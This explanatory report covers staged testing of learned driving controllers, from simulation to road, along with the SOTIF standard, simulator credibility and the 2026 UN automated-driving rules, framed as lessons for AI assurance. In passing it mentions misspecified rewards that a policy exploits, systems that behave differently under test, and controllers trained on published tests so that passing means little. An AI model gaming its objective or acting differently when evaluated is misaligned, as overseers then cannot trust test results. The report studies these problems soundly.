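# Staged testing of learned vehicle controllers, and what it offers AI assurance

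## Learned controllers, their objectives and the need for staged tests

A learned controller is software that controls a machine using a rule it learned in training, whereas older controllers follow a rule that engineers wrote. This rule is called a *policy*, a function that maps what a system observes to what it does. In a car, the observations may be camera images and the car's speed, and the actions are steering, braking and accelerating.

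Car makers first run a new policy on a simulated vehicle in a simulated world, then replace simulated parts with real ones until the whole car is driving in traffic. Road testing alone would not be enough, for reasons given in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). Showing with statistical confidence that a system matches the fatality rate of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, a software change can call for fresh evidence, and road tests expose other people to the failures the tests are meant to find. Regulators are now writing the staged approach into law. New United Nations rules for automated driving require manufacturers to provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real-world trials, as UN News (2026) reported in June. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft on 30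 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

### A policy in closed loop

One car following another is about the simplest driving task there is. The follower observes its own speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the difference between the two speeds. Its policy returns an acceleration a, so the whole controller is a function from three numbers to one, which is also how *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) sets the problem up. A simulator then moves both cars forward by a short interval Δt. If the leader holds a steady speed, the update is:

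new speed = v + a·Δt

new gap = s + (leader's speed − v)·Δt − ½·a·Δt²

The new values go back to the policy, which returns another acceleration. The simulations in *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) repeat a similar cycle ten times a second. This is a *closed loop* because each action changes the next observation. In an open-loop test, the policy receives a fixed recording, so its outputs don't change the next frame.

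Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, so that the follower's correct acceleration is zero, but its policy accelerates at 0.1 m/s². An open-loop test, which scores the policy frame by frame against a recording, shows a constant error of 0.1 m/s², which looks harmless. When the policy actually drives the car, the error accumulates. After 10 seconds the follower has lost 5 m of its gap, and after 20 seconds it has lost 20 m and is travelling at 22 m/s only 10 m behind the leader. Feedback can also limit the error. If the policy reduces its acceleration by 0.05 m/s² for each metre of gap lost, and by a little more while it is still closing in, the car settles 2 m too close. Whether errors grow or die out depends on how the policy responds in states that its own errors caused, and an open-loop test never reaches those states.

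*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) compared how driving models plan on recorded frames with how they drive in simulation. On single frames from recorded human drives, four leading models planned 86–95% of turns correctly under a strict rule. When the same models drove for themselves in three photorealistic simulators, they passed 9–68% of turns under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and the simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%, so the turns were drivable. Inside junctions, the plan of one model, garage, left a 1 m corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when it started from the human driver's positions, and on 12% when it started from positions the model had reached by itself. When the researchers rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry, each of three models failed roughly a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise passed, though only when the rotation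 was to one particular side, and the samples were small (17 to 44 turns per model). Moving the car sideways by 5 cm made almost no difference.

### Where the objective comes from

A policy also needs something to aim at, and the oldest way to supply it is to write it down. An engineer might score the following car at every instant by a cost such as

cost = w₁·(s − T·v)² + w₂·a²

where T is the time gap the car should keep, in seconds, and the weights w₁ and w₂ trade correct distance against a smooth ride. A planner can then search for the controls with the lowest total cost, within the limits of the vehicle's dynamics and the space free of obstacles; Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, give this as the standard formulation. Alternatively, reinforcement learning fits a policy by trial and error so that it collects as much reward (the reverse of cost)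 as possible. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) names CaRL and GIGAFlow as driving systems that learned from handcrafted rewards in this way.

Such a goal is a *specified objective*, and it can be badly specified. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a designer who adds a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane to existing rewards for safety. The car may then end up following slow traffic indefinitely, which nobody wanted. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), other handwritten rewards allow more risk than their designers meant, or rank outcomes in an order that people would reject. However, these mistakes are in formulas that someone can read and correct.

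Imitation learning does not need the formula. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, developers record a skilled driver and fit the policy to reproduce the driver's action in each recorded state. The policy is trained on states the expert visited, but in closed-loop driving its own actions can lead it into different ones. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and because of it *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats a low error on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient for good driving. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a common remedy called DAgger, in which the policy drives, an expert labels the states it reached with the correct actions, and the policy is trained again with these examples added to the data. Gao and colleagues tried this on an open-source lane-keeping model that its developers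 had not designed for sharp turns. Further training on driving logs raised its pass rate on one simulator's turns from 19% to 51%, and a closed-loop stage with DAgger raised it to 76%.

Inverse reinforcement learning also begins with demonstrations, but infers the reward the driver seems to have been pursuing. *Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control and Impacts on Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses the usual form of cost, a weighted sum of driving features much like the formula above. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the behaviour they produce has the same average features as the driver's own. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) recovers a reward over speed and gap from a person's drives with cruise control off, plus the moments when the person overrides it with a pedal. The preferred gap at each speed is the one with the highest reward.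 A learned reward may carry over to places the expert never went. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to prefer roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, where a cloned policy would only have learned to turn right at a certain junction. However, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

Language models get much of their objective from a fourth source, human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

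1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Driving research has a relative of the method: *AED* (2025) extends to traffic a technique in which a language model learns reward functions from human preferences.

Of these four, only a written reward or cost specifies the goal in advance. Behaviour cloning has no stated goal, only a record of what somebody did. Inverse reinforcement learning and preference training produce a scoring function whose numbers can be inspected, but those numbers are an estimate of what people want, drawn from a limited sample of what they did or chose. In all three cases the objective is unwritten, and the policy works towards an *inferred objective*. In practice, written and inferred objectives are mixed. Hu and colleagues found that learned planners mostly handle the upper-level choices of path and manoeuvre, with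 conventional methods beneath them as a safety layer. In such a car, "hit nothing" may be written down while "follow at a comfortable distance" is learned from data.

### What a test checks

A test places the policy in a *scenario*, which describes the road, the conditions, the other road users and how those users behave over time. The international standards body ISO (2022) also includes goals in its definition, such as staying between the lane markings. Scenarios should cover the *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the following car, the ODD might be dry motorways at 60 to 130 km/h.

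The outcome is a *test verdict*, pass or fail. Where part of the scenario is simulated, the verdict depends on *fidelity*, meaning how accurately the simulation reproduces a chosen property of reality. A simulator may have high fidelity for braking distances and low fidelity for camera images. A simulation that is easier than reality hides failures, and one that adds problems of its own leads engineers to look for defects that do not exist. Lambertenghi and colleagues call these false confidence and false alarms, respectively. More lifelike images do not necessarily reduce either.

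Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from *validation*, which checks that a system meeting them is good enough for its use. The SOTIF standard defines validation as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the system will meet the criteria for acceptable risk with sufficient confidence. If the requirement is a time gap of at least 1.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead, verification could involve measuring the gap in a thousand scenarios, while validation would involve finding out whether 1.5 seconds keeps people safe behind a lorry on a downhill stretch.

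### Faults, and inadequacy without a fault

Two standards each cover part of the safety of such systems. ISO 26262, whose vocabulary appears in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as when a radar cable breaks or a programming error stops the brake command from going out. Its part on system development (ISO, 2018) does not cover the nominal performance of these systems, and the series as a whole assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as designed.

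ISO 21448 covers the case where that assumption fails. It deals with the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that is not broken but is inadequate for the situation. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a motorway. Every component works as built, but the system has a *functional insufficiency*, here a limit in what it can recognise. Some circumstance of the scenario, the *triggering condition*, turns that limit into hazardous behaviour. An insufficiency can also lie in the specification. In ISO's example, a cruise control has an incomplete headway specification, so the car fails to keep a safe distance from the one in front.

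The distinction between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, but separates the two because they need different countermeasures. The distinction is still useful for learned controllers. If a car-following controller learned to leave too short a gap from an impatient driver, it has no broken part or bug for a search for faults to find. ISO says the causes that SOTIF addresses are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning, and it includes the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in the standard's scope.

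### The V-model

ISO 26262 arranges development as a V. Engineers work down the left side, breaking a safety goal for the vehicle into requirements for the system, then the software, then single units of code. They then work up the right side, assembling the pieces and testing each level against the design at the same level on the left. The table follows the steps in the standard's system and software parts, the latter of which lists three levels of software design and three of testing (ISO, 2018). The middle column is an illustration.

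| Design level | For the following car | Matching test level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal for the vehicle | Do not run into the car ahead | Safety validation of the vehicle |
| System requirements and architecture | Radar, computer and brakes together stop the car within a set distance | Integration and testing of the system |
| Software safety requirements | Command full braking when the gap falls below a limit | Testing of the embedded software |
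| Software architecture | The tracking module passes gap and closing speed to the planner | Software integration and verification |
| Software unit | One function computes the time gap from distance and speed | Unit verification |

The software company itemis explains in *ISO 26262* that a chain of documents has to link every safety goal to the test cases that check it. Simulation and real hardware are used on the right side of the V-model, in stages such as software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop, which differ in how much of the car is real.

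A learned policy leaves a gap in the left side because its millions of parameters came from data and a training procedure rather than from a software requirement. Testers can accept this gap as long as the levels above are intact, because they can still check the policy's behaviour against a written requirement for the system. An inferred objective is harder to accept because part of the requirement then comes from training too.

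### Tests against an inferred requirement

Suppose the cruise control that learned its gap from one driver was trained only on demonstrations in dry weather. Engineers check that the car holds the learned gap in simulation, then with the real computer, then on a track, and it passes each time. These tests show that the car carries out its estimate of the driver's wishes, but not that the estimate is right in the rain. A separate written criterion, such as a requirement that the car be able to stop if the car ahead brakes at full force on a wet road, could expose the error at any stage. No one has written such a criterion for much of what people want from a driver, and for even more of what they want from an AI assistant. The wording of the SOTIF standard raises the same difficulty. ISO defines the intended functionality as the "specified functionality", but when the objective is inferred,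 what people intend can differ from what anyone has specified.

Staged tests compare behaviour with a requirement. What can they show when part of that requirement was inferred? The evidence includes standards and engineering practice, statistical and theoretical results on what passing tests and observed behaviour can establish, and experiments that repeat a test at different stages. It also includes case studies of learned controllers that went from simulation to real vehicles, records of deployed cars and of systems that behave differently under test, and early attempts to apply automotive methods to general AI systems.

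## What each test stage makes real and what it can reveal

Most tests of a driving system combine real parts with simulated ones, and the usual names for the stages describe the combination only loosely. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore break a test set-up down into six components:

- *Scenario*: the road and conditions such as weather. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because other road users form a component of their own.
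- *Actors*: the other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and how they behave.
- *Perception*: the sensors and what they deliver to the driving software.
- *Localization*: the estimate of the car's own position and motion.
- *Actuation*: steering, brakes and throttle, and how the vehicle responds to them.
- *Control computer*: the hardware that runs the driving software, and the software itself.

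The table gives a common arrangement for each stage, though laboratories vary.

| Stage | What is real | Faults that first become visible | Speed and danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop (MiL) | Nothing; even the driving logic is a model | Bad decisions, such as braking too late | Thousands of runs overnight; no danger |
| Software-in-the-loop (SiL) | The driving software, on an ordinary computer | Coding errors and mismatches between modules | Slower, because of image rendering, but many runs in parallel; no danger |
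| Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) | Control computer, sometimes brake or steering parts | Delays, overloaded processors, lost messages | Real time only, one run per rig; little danger |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) | Control computer, actuation, usually localization | Slow brakes, tyre and suspension effects | Real time plus resetting the car; some danger to staff |
| Mixed reality | As in ViL, plus the road and some of the actors and sensing | Wrong responses in situations too crowded or risky to stage | As in ViL, with more preparation |
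| Proving ground | All six, though the actors are dummies or hired drivers | Glare, spray, stray radar reflections, poor grip | A few dozen runs a day; danger to staff |
| Supervised road driving | All six | Situations that nobody planned, needless braking | Very slow for rare events; danger to the public |

### One braking controller from model to road

Suppose an emergency-braking controller has learned from recordings of human drivers when to brake. In the test, a car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a dry road towards a stationary lorry at the end of a queue. Full braking slows the car by 8 m/s every second, so it needs 25² ÷ (2 × 8) = 39 m to stop. The engineers' only written criterion is that the car must stop before it reaches the lorry. The figures for this car are illustrative.

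In model-in-the-loop testing, a few equations simulate the car's motion, and the controller receives the exact distance to the stationary lorry and the closing speed. The controller starts braking 38 m from the lorry, because nearly all its training examples had a moving vehicle ahead, and the car hits the lorry at about 4 m/s. The engineers add stationary vehicles to the training data, and the next version starts braking at 45 m. This is the least expensive stage for finding bad decisions, but it can't reveal problems caused by misread images or slow brakes because the model includes neither.

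Software-in-the-loop testing adds the real driving software. A simulator renders camera images, and the perception module has to find the lorry in them before the controller can react. Engineers can now see errors between modules, such as when one sends a speed in km/h and the next expects m/s. The simulator also includes an assumed delay of 150 ms between an image and the start of braking, during which the car covers 3.75 m. The car needs 42.8 m in total and stops 2.2 m short of the lorry, so it passes.

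That pass depends on the assumed delay. In many software-in-the-loop set-ups, simulated time stops while the software computes, so the simulated car doesn't move any further if an image takes twice as long to process as the engineers expected.

At the hardware-in-the-loop stage, the simulation runs in real time and no longer pauses while the driving software computes. The car's own control unit replaces the ordinary computer and exchanges data with the simulation over high-speed links, as *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Zhang, Badakis and colleagues, 2025) describes. On this unit, the braking software shares a processor with other programs, so images queue up and the delay rises from 150 ms to 250 ms. At 25 m/s, the car travels another 2.5 m in that extra time. It now needs 45.3 m to stop and hits the lorry at about 8 km/h. The driving software is the same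 version that passed the earlier test, and repeating that test a million times with a 150 ms delay would not have revealed the fault.

Test equipment can introduce its own timing errors. Zhang and colleagues connect their simulator to model cars through ROS, a common robotics framework that does not run in strict real time. The interval between updates therefore varies, and they warn that using the average interval may not predict the car's motion precisely. An engineer who measures an unexpected delay of 100 ms has to find out whether the car or the test equipment caused it.

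In this case it belongs to the car. The engineers give the braking program priority on the processor, which brings the delay back to 150 ms. They also retrain the controller to start braking at 50 m. In simulation, the car now stops with 7.2 m to spare.

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing then puts a real car on rollers or empty tarmac and feeds it sensor data about a simulated lorry. The brake model had applied full force at once, but the real brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up to it, which adds about 3.7 m to the stopping distance. The car stops 3.5 m from where the lorry would be.

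This stage is expensive and takes a lot of room with full-size vehicles, so Zhang and colleagues used one-tenth-scale cars. Their 7 m by 3 m laboratory floor represents a 70 m by 30 m neighbourhood, and a projector displays the streets on it. The cars have real, though miniature, on-board computers and actuators. Virtual sensors supply each car's view of its surroundings, and its position comes from a motion-capture system, which ordinary roads do not have. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that small-scale physical tests do not by themselves show that results transfer to full-size vehicles.

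Zhang and colleagues also placed a rule-based filter between the controller and the wheels. When a pedestrian or red light is more than 15 m away, the filter passes on the controller's speed command. At closer distances it substitutes a lower speed, and below a shorter emergency distance it stops the car. The filter protects people around the car, but it can also let a bad controller pass every run by correcting it each time. Engineers therefore need to record how often the filter intervened as well as whether the car stopped.

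Mixed reality adds real surroundings and some real road users. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a platform for testing vehicles that share what their sensors detect. Such tests may need more connected vehicles than an organisation owns, so researchers add virtual ones and choose the proportion for each experiment. For the braking car, engineers could have a virtual child step out from behind a real parked van. However, if software inserts the child after the camera has taken its picture, the test cannot show whether the camera would have picked out a real child in the shade. The platform's developers had shown that it worked on a real vehicle, but they took their measurements in simulation and were still working on a measure of how closely the simulation agrees with the real vehicle.

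On a proving ground, a soft dummy replaces the virtual lorry, and the sensors receive real light and radar waves in real weather. If wet asphalt reduces braking to 6 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 52 m even without any delay, more than the 50 m at which the controller starts to brake. The engineers could have simulated a wet road earlier, but they needed the track to learn how much grip to simulate. They must now make the controller brake earlier in the wet or restrict the operational design domain to lower speeds.

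Finally, the car drives in traffic with a safety driver at the wheel. Emergencies are rare and nobody would stage one among the public, so road tests mainly reveal unnecessary braking, such as for a bridge's shadow or a car parked on the outside of a bend. Measurement is also harder. Spence, in a 2019 presentation on validation in several tiers, notes that engineers know the objects and their movements in virtual and track tests, but know little of this on the road, where they rely on takeovers by the safety driver and on testers' notes. For example, engineers can measure in a simulator that the car stopped 3.5 m from a lorry, but on the road they learn that it misjudged a distance only if somebody notices.

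### The gates between stages

A *gate* is a set of conditions that a system must meet before it moves to the next test stage. Entry criteria cover whether the test is ready. Engineers must have fixed the software version, listed the scenarios, checked the measuring equipment and shown that any simulator is good enough for the purpose. Exit criteria cover the results. To leave software-in-the-loop testing, the braking controller might need to have no collisions in 10,000 variations of the lorry scenario, no more than a set number of needless stops, and no unexplained failures. Some criteria protect people. For example, a team would want the timing results from the hardware rig before testing late braking in front of its own staff.

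Engineers then rerun some of the scenarios at the next stage. They can't repeat all 10,000 on a track, so they would choose some ordinary cases and the ones that came closest to failing. It also makes sense to include a few that failed, to see whether the failures are real or caused by the simulator.

The comparison should cover safety margins as well as verdicts. In the example, the car passed with 7.2 m to spare in simulation and 3.5 m on the real brakes. If the team allows a difference of 1 m between stages, the gate stays closed despite the two passes. The engineers trace the difference to the brake model, correct it and rerun the simulations. Every run at this speed that had passed with less than 3.7 m to spare now fails, so one stop with a real car has changed the verdict on perhaps hundreds of simulated stops. A later section covers experiments on how often verdicts carry over between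 stages.

After a failure or a software change, the system goes back to the earliest stage that the fix or change could affect. If engineers replace a loose connector, they may only need to repeat the hardware tests. If they change conventional code, they can often retest only the functions that depend on the altered lines. They can't limit retesting this way after retraining a policy, because retraining can shift millions of parameters at once. Examples that taught the controller about stationary lorries may also have changed how it responds to cyclists. A retrained controller should therefore start again at the first stage with the full set of scenarios, which is a strong practical reason to keep the early stages fast.

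Gates are good at catching faults that appear when a real part replaces a simulated one, such as the processor delay and the slow brakes. They are much worse at catching mistakes in an inferred objective. If the recorded drivers habitually braked late for cyclists, the controller will brake late in the model, on the rig and on the track, so its outputs will agree closely at every gate.

### How engineers judge the simulator

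Engineers need to know whether they can trust the results of each simulated stage. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the vehicle development and testing standards body ASAM, explains that a model is simplified by design. A good model leaves out the complexity that doesn't matter and keeps the rest realistic enough. Engineers check this by comparing the model's results with real experiments, and ASAM holds that nobody can value simulation results correctly in *homologation*, the official approval of a vehicle, without that comparison. Physical tests therefore check both the car and the simulator used for the thousands of runs that will never take place on a track.

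For the braking car, the engineers might measure twenty real stops, use ten to adjust the brake model, and keep the other ten to check its predictions. If the model predicts those ten stopping distances to within half a metre, the engineers have some reason to trust it for dry roads at the speeds they measured. The result does not support trusting the model for ice, or trusting the camera images, which these stops did not involve.

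The evidence for simulators is often narrower than the claim it supports. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in driving tests. Although 94% report some validation or measurement, only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that shows only that simulated images resemble real ones does not establish whether the car would brake at the same moment in both.

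A simulation can also be inaccurate when each of its models is accurate enough on its own. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, a June 2026 critique of five frameworks for judging simulations, finds that all five assess single models and that methods for judging an assembly of models remain unresolved. Suppose that, in the version where the braking car stopped with 2.2 m to spare, the tyre model overstates the braking by 3%, the delay model is 30 ms too short, and the simulated sensor detects the lorry half a metre too early. Correcting these errors would reduce the margin by 1.2 m, 0.75 m and 0.5 m. An assessor looking at one model at a time could accept all three, because each error is smaller than the margin, but together they come to almost 2.5 m, enough to turn the pass into a collision.

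One of the five frameworks is a European law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the procedures for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble, it sets parameters for the traffic scenarios, criteria for whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant hazards, and criteria for judging validation results, particularly those from *virtual toolchains*, the linked programs that make up a simulation. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* calls these rules a useful baseline, but says they are general and qualitative, and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.

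According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception*, three UN regulations for more limited systems already accept virtual tests as evidence for approval, provided that the manufacturer validates the results against physical tests at the same facility. These are Regulations 152 (emergency braking), 157 (automated lane keeping) and 171 (driver assistance).

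The newest attempt at a common method is ISO/PAS 34506:2026 (PAS stands for publicly available specification). Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that ISO published it in November 2026 to give developers, test organisations and regulators a shared way of showing that virtual results are trustworthy. It considers a simulation at three levels: performance, development process and usage. In the braking example, evidence on performance would include the comparison with measured stops. Evidence on the development process might show who built the brake model, what data they used, and how they control new versions. Evidence on usage would show whether the engineers use the model only for what it can represent. A brake model with an excellent record on dry roads would fail on usage if someone relied on it to approve the car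 for snow.

Validation methods are still developing. In November 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, presented research on verifying and validating simulation models of automated driving and on validating augmented-reality tests, according to its *Report to Congress*. Delegates at a UN workshop in May 2026 discussed extending the new rules on virtual testing to other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need among the points they had yet to agree on.

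### What the new UN rules require of tests

In June 2026, WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, adopted two similar texts on automated driving for two legal systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It could enter into force at the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it has no direct force there. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin bringing all or part of such a regulation into its national rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

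Regulators call virtual, track and real-world tests the three pillars of the evidence, and manufacturers have to demonstrate the credibility of each, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A track test can mislead if, for instance, a dummy pedestrian reflects radar more strongly than a person does. The draft regulation emphasised that users of a simulation toolchain must understand it well enough to know its limits, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Authorities would judge whether each test environment is suitable, and could call for demonstrations, audits or further tests. Some of the simulation requirements cover the qualifications of individuals who work on the toolchain, to which the US car industry's Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected.

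The rules also ask how much of the operational design domain the tests cover. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. The manufacturer must describe how it finds and selects scenarios, including:

- *nominal* situations, meaning ordinary driving
- *critical* situations, which need prompt action to avoid or soften a crash
- *failure* situations, in which a fault such as a dead sensor compromises the driving

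The manufacturer must also state its method, metrics and targets for "reasonable" coverage of the domain and its boundaries. Assessors check that the tests are consistent and relevant, and that the virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the manufacturer's claims. Coverage can refer to the situations tested or to the driving abilities the system demonstrated.

Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, and its summary that "miles driven is not evidence" goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, which include real-world driving as one of the three pillars. Still, total mileage would not be enough without an account of the situations encountered. The quoted paragraphs also give no figure for reasonable coverage, so the manufacturer proposes a target and the assessor decides whether to accept it.

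Authorities can run confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal from April 2026 to clarify how authorities choose the scenarios. The choice depends on the driving feature, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the manufacturer's safety case, and the tests may be virtual if they are within the toolchain's capabilities. A proposal from the engineering association SAE in the same month, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for tests of them. This would be valuable for assessing a learned system, because situations its developers did not think to test may well be missing from its training data too.

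Much of the detail will depend on a draft guidance document that uses examples to explain the requirements, including those on simulation credibility. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Safety cases instead of fixed pass marks

Older vehicle rules often prescribe a manoeuvre and a limit, such as a stop from a given speed within a given distance. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the new rules told WP.29 that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A *safety management system* is the set of processes a company uses to find and control risks, and under the new rules auditors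 examine it across the product's whole life. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The main argument for this approach is that automated vehicles differ too much for one list of tests. A slow campus shuttle and a motorway lorry face few of the same scenarios. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir of the university, who co-led the work on the ISO simulation standard, praised the rules for applying to any technology and use, and for preventing a patchwork of national approaches. AAMVA (2026), the US motor vehicle administrators' association, also supported the focus on performance rather than prescription. A fixed set of published tests is also a poor fit for learned controllers, because developers can train on it, and passing is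 then little evidence of how the controller will handle other situations. A safety case also has to remain valid as the software changes. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, considers this a significant advantage over documentation that a manufacturer produces once.

The drawback is that nobody can say in advance how much testing is enough. The draft global regulation required a system to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that no one can currently measure this standard, and that the rules on validation set no threshold for when testing is complete. Consumer Reports largely agreed about the human benchmark, calling the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. Carmakers and consumer advocates usually disagree about vehicle rules, so their agreement about the benchmark deserves weight.

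The Alliance and Consumer Reports draw opposite conclusions about who should check the argument. The Alliance doubts that third-party testers have the technical capacity to assess these systems across the full range of complex situations, and considers many of the process rules too prescriptive. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether a vehicle is safe enough. That concern is most pressing in the United States, where no authority approves a vehicle before sale. Under Regulation 185, an authority reviews the safety case before sale, but it will need staff who can recognise a weak simulation.

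China has developed a more detailed method for one part of the problem, compliance with traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*, the method divides compliance into 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, and tests compliance in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. Traffic law suits this approach because legislators have already written down the requirements, which nobody has done for considerate driving.

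Eriksson (2026) raises a more basic objection in *A Laboratory on the Road*, an analysis of the EU's Regulation 2022/1426. Eriksson argues that the regulation judges the system's overall behaviour in scenarios instead of the workings of its components, and shifts part of the task to road tests and surveillance after sale. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment, so that the approval process never settles the remaining uncertainty and the public become subjects in an experiment that continues after the car is on sale. The criticism also applies to the UN rules, because they rely on monitoring in service to find what the tests missed. The defence is that no feasible amount of testing would find everything, so without monitoring the authorities would not know what the tests missed. However, monitoring justifies an early release only if the authorities act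 on what it finds.

*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. The next revision is already under discussion. A successor to the drafting group meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes SOTIF, how to assess a competent and careful driver, and end-to-end systems, in which a single learned policy handles most of the processing from sensor data to driving commands.

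## How the SOTIF standard treats unknown unsafe scenarios

Every test in the previous section began with a scenario that somebody had chosen, such as a lorry standing at the end of a queue. ISO 21448:2022, the SOTIF standard, also requires an argument about scenarios that nobody has thought of. Approval authorities also rely on the standard. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) report that auditors under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping must be competent in it, and that German rules accept compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

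### The four scenario areas

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether the system would behave hazardously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the areas with their numbers. The examples below use the braking car from the previous section.

| Area | Known to the developers? | Hazardous? | Example |
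|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A stationary lorry on a dry road, now that the car starts braking at 50 m |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | The same lorry on wet asphalt, where the car needs 52 m to stop |
| 3 | No | Yes | A polished tanker that reflects the sky, so the camera misses it |
| 4 | No | No | A lorry carrying a boat, which nobody tested but the car would handle well |

The aim is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3. "Unknown" means unknown to the developers. If a test driver happens to follow a polished tanker and records the missed detection, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, although the car is as dangerous as before. It moves to Area 1 once the engineers have fixed the detection and repeated the test. Testing the lorry with the boat would move it straight from Area 4 to Area 1, but until then nobody can tell it apart from a scenario in Area 3. Developers can't list the scenarios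 in Area 3, so they have to estimate the risk from them.

Retraining a learned controller can also move scenarios the other way, so the sorting is only valid for one version of the policy.

### From functional insufficiency to harm

A functional insufficiency can be present in a car for years without hurting anyone. Putze and colleagues trace the steps from an insufficiency to an injury with the example of a truck that has sheets of ice on its roof:

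- *Functional insufficiency*: the car's sensors can see only part of the load on a vehicle ahead.
- *Triggering condition*: there is ice on the truck in front.
- *Hazardous behaviour*: the car does not increase its distance.
- *Hazard*: the distance is too short for a truck that may shed ice.
- *Hazardous event*: the ice comes off while the car is that close.
- *Harm*: the ice hits the car and injures someone inside.

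*Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) diagrams this chain and marks four quantities that determine the risk. *Occurrence* is how often the car meets the triggering condition. *Exposure* concerns being in a situation where the hazard can do harm, which in this example is when the ice falls. *Controllability* is whether someone can still prevent the injury, for example by braking, and *severity* is how bad the injury is.

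An insufficiency in one component does not always affect the whole car. The camera may miss a polished tanker while the radar still detects it. ISO calls the camera's weakness a single-point insufficiency if it leads to hazardous behaviour by itself, and a multiple-point insufficiency if it does so only in combination with weaknesses in other components.

The driver can also contribute to the harm. ISO describes a motorway assistant that steers wrongly under one triggering condition and has a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. For the steering error to cause harm, the driver must be inattentive, and a second triggering condition must prevent the camera from detecting this. ISO classes the inattention as *indirect misuse* because it does not cause the steering error but keeps the driver from correcting it. Switching the assistant on in a town, where it does not respond to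 stop signs, is *direct misuse*, which ISO treats as a potential triggering condition.

### How scenarios become known

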